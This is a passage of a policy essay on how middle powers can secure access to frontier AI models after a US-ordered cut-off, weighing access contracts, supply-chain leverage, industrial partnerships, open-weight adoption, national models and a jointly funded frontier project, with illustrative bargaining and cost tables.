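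If progress is just as fast but cheap models stay close behind (Transform or Die), withholding a model achieves little, and countries differ mainly in how quickly their companies and public offices change. Leicht told Reed that middle powers should make it easier for workers to change jobs, although the obvious political response to AI is to protect existing jobs. In his example, a country that freezes its labour market keeps unemployment at 5 percent for a year or two, but the rate then rises to 15 percent as its companies lose to foreign rivals that reorganised sooner. He offers no evidence for those percentages, and his argument depends on AI disrupting most industries within a few years.

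Slower progress with a large premium (Tiered Access) favours countries that the United States trusts. A model stays near the frontier for longer, so a negotiated right to use it keeps its value, and countries without that right stay behind for longer. If progress is slow and the premium is small (Adopt for Advantage), AI becomes an ordinary product and most of the gains go to whoever uses it well. A government that had paid for its own frontier model would get little in return.

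Progress has been fast in 2026, which puts the world somewhere between Transform or Die and Chokepoint World. The short lags of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro fit Transform or Die, while the June cut-off and November's jump in the score gap fit Chokepoint World. Winter-Levy and colleagues warn that the speed of progress and the size of the premium are linked, since methods that need enormous computing power could increase both.

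### Buying access under contract

Most countries pay American developers to use their models. The blueprint from the Oxford Martin School rates this as cheap at the start but high in dependence. An ordinary contract with Anthropic would not have protected a foreign customer's access in June, because the US government ordered the suspension. Countries are therefore looking for arrangements under which cutting off their access would also hurt the United States.

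The leading proposal is for a country to let American companies build data centres on its territory in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. Leicht says in an 80,000 Hours interview that the guarantee should at least match what commercial customers in the United States get. Forethought argues that data centres abroad would also strengthen AI companies in disputes with their own government. It suggests that governments buy shares in frontier companies once they are listed. It also suggests that heavy use of the companies' models protects a country, because they would lose more by cutting it off.

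The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in this direction. Chatham House says that countries aligned with a superpower get the most advanced technology quickly and avoid much of the cost of developing it, but have little room to adjust if the superpower's priorities change. Asked what the Emirates and Norway had gained from hosting data centres, Leicht said that the Emirati deals had in many ways been a struggle.

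von Thun, in *What Europe 2031 gets wrong*, objects that Washington could shut off foreign-owned data centres in Europe as easily as it shut off the models, and that no European law could prevent it. This is a strong objection if the danger is a political cut-off. It is weaker if the danger is a shortage of chips, because a contract that reserves part of a data centre for local customers protects them from being outbid.

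Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a June 2026 workshop, suggests that a narrower bargain is possible, in which the United States assures access for a few demanding uses and gets safety and security commitments in return. But many governments doubt that Washington would keep its word. The bargain also works best for countries with something to offer, such as India with its data or Brazil with its energy.

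A long contract for access to the best models makes sense only if the gap is large and likely to last. It would also have to cover future models. K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks within about five months, so a ten-year right to use Mythos 5 alone would have lost most of its value within a year.

### Leverage over the supply chain

American developers also depend on other countries. guywj's *The Future's Not Set* summarises a list that Judith Dada published in *The Economist* after the June shutdown. The Netherlands has ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips. South Korea makes high-bandwidth memory, Japan makes chipmaking equipment, Canada and Norway have energy, Germany has industrial data, and Britain has talent and security expertise. Each country's position is fragile alone, but together they might be enough to negotiate access to frontier models.

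A threat to withhold supplies works only if Washington expects to lose more than it would gain from cutting its allies off. Suppose that restricting a model is worth $20 billion to the United States and that retaliation would cost it $100 billion. The threat then deters Washington if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that the allies would retaliate. If American companies found other suppliers and the cost of retaliation fell to $50 billion, that chance would have to exceed 40 percent. Stanford FSI similarly calls leverage a possibly depreciating asset, which a country may be able to use only once before its customers look elsewhere.

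Winter-Levy and colleagues consider such leverage valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI most threatens middle powers. A wider gap would make the leverage more important, but it would also give Washington more to gain from restrictions, so the same chokepoint would protect a country less. If a restriction were worth $60 billion instead of $20 billion, the original threat would need a credibility of 60 percent to deter it.

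New chokepoints take years to build. Vietnam, for example, aims to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1 to 8 percent in ten years (Bennett School, 2026). Britain's Sovereign AI unit works like a venture capital fund and has invested in Isomorphic Labs to build on the country's strength in AI for drug design. The European Union already has leverage through its market, and the Centre for Future Generations suggests that it could demand supply commitments from companies that want to sell there. But excluding companies that refused would deprive Europeans of the models the EU was trying to secure.

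Governments can also give away leverage by accident. Leicht warns in *The Delhi Gap* that a country that underestimates AI may sell its main source of leverage, such as a chip-equipment maker or a valuable dataset, to a great power for a quick profit.

### Industrial data and who profits from it

Leicht and Caffarra disagree most sharply about Europe's factories. Siemens is betting heavily on industrial AI, where European manufacturers have data that could give them an edge (Forsdick, 2026, *Can Europe's industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?*). In October 2026, the German government and Nvidia signed a declaration of intent to develop AI models for industrial machinery (Daws, 2026, *Germany and NVIDIA sign industrial AI declaration in Berlin*).

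Leicht's essay "Alliance Engine" proposes that American developers supply the models and allies supply factories, data and expertise. As Caffarra summarises it, governments should push manufacturers into joint ventures with American developers, subsidise them, and loosen the rules on industrial data. Each side would need the other, so neither could take all the profit. The proposal is a change of mind for Leicht, who had been sceptical of Europe's plans for industrial AI.

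Caffarra replies that the decisive issue is who controls the system once the factory and the model are integrated, and that a contract won't settle this. Caffarra thinks Europe already lost the cloud market to American companies, and that Leicht's plan would extend its dependence from the cloud into the factory. The alternative is for Europe to build its own stack, from computing power to applications.

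A simple bargaining model shows how much depends on the size of the gap. Suppose a manufacturer and an American developer can together make a product worth 100. Alone, the manufacturer could earn m by using an open-weight model, and the developer could earn d by working with someone else. If they split equally whatever the partnership adds, then

manufacturer's share = m + (100 − m − d) / 2

The numbers in the table are invented.

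| Situation | m | d | Manufacturer gets | Developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models are close behind | 70 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| Open-weight models are far behind | 30 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| The factory can no longer run without the developer's model | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| The developer can also sell what it learned to a rival | 10 | 40 | 35 | 65 |

The last row is the outcome Caffarra fears. The manufacturer's 35 is slightly better than the 30 it would have earned by staying out if the gap is wide, but only half of the 70 it could have earned alone if the gap is narrow. Leicht's plan is therefore tolerable if the frontier pulls away, even if Caffarra is right about lock-in, but a bad mistake if open-weight models keep up. Leicht also disagrees with Caffarra's view that the gap has narrowed.

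A manufacturer can improve its terms under either view. It can keep an open-weight model tested and ready to use, which stops m from falling. It can also supply fresh data continuously instead of handing over its archive, so the developer still needs the manufacturer in later years. Caffarra's remedy, a European stack, is affordable if open-weight models are good enough to build on. If they aren't, the stack would need a European frontier model.

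### Adopting second-tier models widely

Open-weight models have low direct costs, according to the Oxford Martin School's blueprint, and companies can start using them at once. The Mistral customer that moved to Chinese models on European servers halved its costs. Most of the expense is for servers, security, staff and reorganising work.

Stanford FSI expects many countries to combine access to foreign models with cheaper multilingual models of their own, often adapted from foreign open-weight models. It finds that these countries often haven't worked out which uses need frontier AI and which can rely on good-enough AI. Until a government works this out, it can't tell how much a four-month lag matters.

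Middle powers could also act together. Stanford FSI describes a "third stack" of open-source models and varied hardware, for which they would agree on common standards and pool their purchasing power. But the United States would have a reason to offer individual members a better deal, and each would be tempted to leave for it.

Leicht argues in *The Delhi Gap* that rules favouring open or "sovereign" AI would leave a country's companies uncompetitive. This is a good argument against forcing companies to use weaker models, but not against letting them choose. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, also think adoption is the race middle powers can win, though they mean adoption of frontier AI. Adopting an open-weight model takes largely the same skills and reorganisation, so a company that starts with one can switch to a better model later.

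The blueprint adds that licences can limit what users do with open-weight models; Meta, for example, bars most military uses of Llama. It is less clear about how far these models trail the frontier, giving three months for some capabilities in one place and more than six months overall in another. With either lag, widespread adoption is a sensible main strategy for work that only has to meet a fixed standard, but a poor one for defence against opponents with frontier access.

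### National models

Several middle powers support their own AI developers. Fortune (2026) reports that ASML led a $2 billion funding round that valued Mistral at $14 billion, that Sakana AI is working on domestic AI infrastructure in Japan, and that South Korea is backing a large state-led effort. In Germany, Aleph Alpha released Kolibri, an open-weight reasoning model for German and English, on 3 October 2026. *Kolibri and Europe's Emerging Industrial AI Ecosystem* (Hoeijmakers, 2026) finds the research, industrial capital and cloud infrastructure growing up around the model more interesting than its use as a chatbot.

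None of these countries has a model near the frontier. The best numerical evidence for this is indirect. Leaving non-Chinese open-weight models out of the 17-benchmark analysis made little difference after July 2024, so French, Korean and Canadian open-weight models had almost never reached a new score before a Chinese model did. The best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four to ten months, so these models must have trailed it by more. That evidence predates Kolibri and doesn't cover closed national models, but Leicht also judges that Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha have not come close to parity.

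Money explains much of this. Mistral's $2 billion funding round equaled about one month of the computing costs Anthropic was due to pay in the second quarter of 2026.

A country that loses access to closed models can fall back on Chinese open-weight ones. As long as those are stronger than a general-purpose national model, building one doesn't improve the country's fallback. It is still insurance in case Chinese developers stop publishing their models or a government bans them. A national model may also be worth having for a neglected language, or for defence work that a ministry won't trust to a foreign model.

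In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) argues that a national "fast-follower", a developer that stays a few months behind, doesn't solve the problem of being denied access to the best models. If Washington withholds those models, followers can no longer see or distil them, and a second-best model doesn't protect a country against those who have the best. If Washington doesn't withhold them, importing is cheaper. This argument leaves out the cases in between, such as an outage of a few weeks, when a six-month-old model would keep most services running. Leicht concedes that followers weaken American leverage and let companies train models on sensitive data in private, and he supports them as ordinary industrial policy. In *The Delhi Gap*, he worries that governments will spend years on "fake sovereignty" instead of securing imports and bottlenecks.

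### A joint frontier model

The Oxford Martin School's November 2025 blueprint proposes that middle powers share the cost of training frontier models and then each pay to run their own copies. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the blueprint, compares this to writing a book together and printing it separately.

The partnership would have a few core sites. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive licences in return, with CERN and Airbus as rough precedents. According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left for American companies years ago, so it is a count of potential recruits.

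The blueprint projects that the most expensive training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the largest computing cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. It relies on the European Union's planned "gigafactories", five data centres with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Leicht's estimate in *The Moonshot* is far higher, about $500 billion over four years.

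| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and data centres to hold them | 275–300 |
| Keeping voters on side, for instance with electricity subsidies | 80 |
| Staff, including about 150 senior researchers | 65 |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Computing power until the new data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

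The blueprint prices single training runs and clusters, and notes that these aren't annual budgets. Leicht tries to price everything needed to reach the frontier, including experiments and politics. His estimate of 3 million chips is six times what the gigafactories would hold at their minimum size. He says his numbers could be off by a lot but are probably of the right order of magnitude. Recent spending supports his higher estimate, because Anthropic's computing bill for a single quarter of 2026 was due to exceed the blueprint's price for that year's largest cluster. However, much of that bill goes on serving customers.

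The project faces harder problems than its cost. Leicht thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely members, and $125 billion a year is roughly half a percent of their combined economic output. But the project would need American chips, and Washington could block their export. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", under which the coalition would respond to a block by withholding chipmaking machines and materials. That would use up leverage the same countries could otherwise use to secure access to American models. The United States could also offer individual members a better deal to leave, and finance ministries would have to borrow for a venture with no clear customers. Leicht told Reed that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost.

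The two plans also differ on the value of a project that falls short. The blueprint says the investment would still have some value, because even a failed attempt would leave behind trained people, datasets and infrastructure. Leicht thinks a project that ends up as a follower is not worth pursuing as an answer to American control. These judgements are compatible, because the by-products could be useful without replacing a frontier model that a country had lost access to.

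Leicht's estimate seems to contradict *The Delhi Gap*, which assumed that middle powers can't build frontier AI. Between the two essays, he wrote *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, a plan for luring an American developer abroad, after the Pentagon moved to bar Anthropic from defence contracts. After the June cut-off, he conceded that sceptics like himself had dismissed a joint project too readily. He argues that if frontier AI is decisive and the United States can't be trusted, middle powers can only be certain if they have their own frontier model. But he still expects governments to refuse, and he presents the essay as both a plan and an explanation of why it won't work. So his view of what is likely hardly changed, and by October he was again arguing for integration with American developers.

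A joint project makes sense only if the gap is large and lasting and access is unreliable. It would also be hardest to carry out under those conditions, because leading developers who advance quickly and share little are the most difficult to catch up with.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) sets a more modest goal. It accepts that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but argues that middle powers can keep meaningful control over their technology by working together. Chatham House's June paper draws a similar lesson from earlier cyber crises, in which countries did better when they cooperated. Such cooperation is also harder to break up than a joint frontier project. If one member stops sharing reports of software flaws, the rest can continue, but a frontier project might not survive losing a member that held its chips or much of its funding.

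### What experts expect

Foreign-policy experts are split on how widely the ability to build frontier AI models will be spread in 2035. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a CFR survey that collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Of the respondents, 46 percent expected only two or three actors to have this ability, and 54 percent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other actors. Only 10 percent chose a position near the middle of the scale, so the near-even split reflects two opposed camps rather than shared uncertainty.

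The respondents agreed more about events that could change the outcome. Over 65 percent said that a major open-source frontier release would spread the ability to build frontier models. Over 60 percent thought that a serious accident or the nationalisation of a frontier developer would concentrate that ability. More than 80 percent expected little coherence in how countries govern AI. If they are right, a coalition that relies on a global agreement on access would face a long delay.

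The survey is weak evidence about which camp is right. Of those who gave their location, 84 percent were in North America, and only 39 percent of respondents rated themselves as familiar with technical developments in AI. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61 percent expected concentration, compared with 32 percent of those aged 65 or over. The survey closed four days after the June cut-off, so few answers could have taken the cut-off into account. Its question was also about who will be able to build frontier models, not who will be allowed to use them.

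### Steps that work in either case

With experts this divided, a policy that pays off in both futures is worth more than one that is ideal in a single future.

| Step | If the second tier keeps up | If the frontier pulls away |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganising work around AI | Brings most of the available gains | Makes more of whatever access remains |
| Testing which uses need the best model | Shows where cheaper models will do | Shows which access to negotiate for |
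| Building data centres under domestic control | Run open-weight models | Run the fallback, or host frontier models |
| Keeping supply-chain positions | Earn export income | Give some protection against denial |
| Signing a long contract for frontier access | Costs more than it is worth | Valuable if the United States honours it |
| Training a general-purpose national model | Adds little to open-weight models | Probably too weak to replace the frontier |
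| Building a joint frontier model | Duplicates what is cheaply available | The only full substitute, if it succeeds |

A government would not regret reorganising work, testing AI systems, building domestic data centres or securing positions in the supply chain if its forecast of the gap turned out wrong, though all of these cost money and the data centres depend on American chips. The same can be true of a contract that is short or lets the customer leave once open-weight models reach an agreed standard. A national model is mainly a bet that Chinese developers will stop publishing open-weight models, and a joint frontier model is a bet that the gap will be wide and that Washington will withhold access.

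A government can wait to commit until it knows more, but waiting can raise the cost. By Leicht's figures, a joint project that costs $500 billion today would cost $700 billion in a year. If a year would show whether the project was needed, waiting would be cheaper on average unless the chance of needing it were above 71 percent (500/700). That calculation leaves out the harm a country would suffer while it caught up, and the possibility that the United States would no longer sell it the chips by then.
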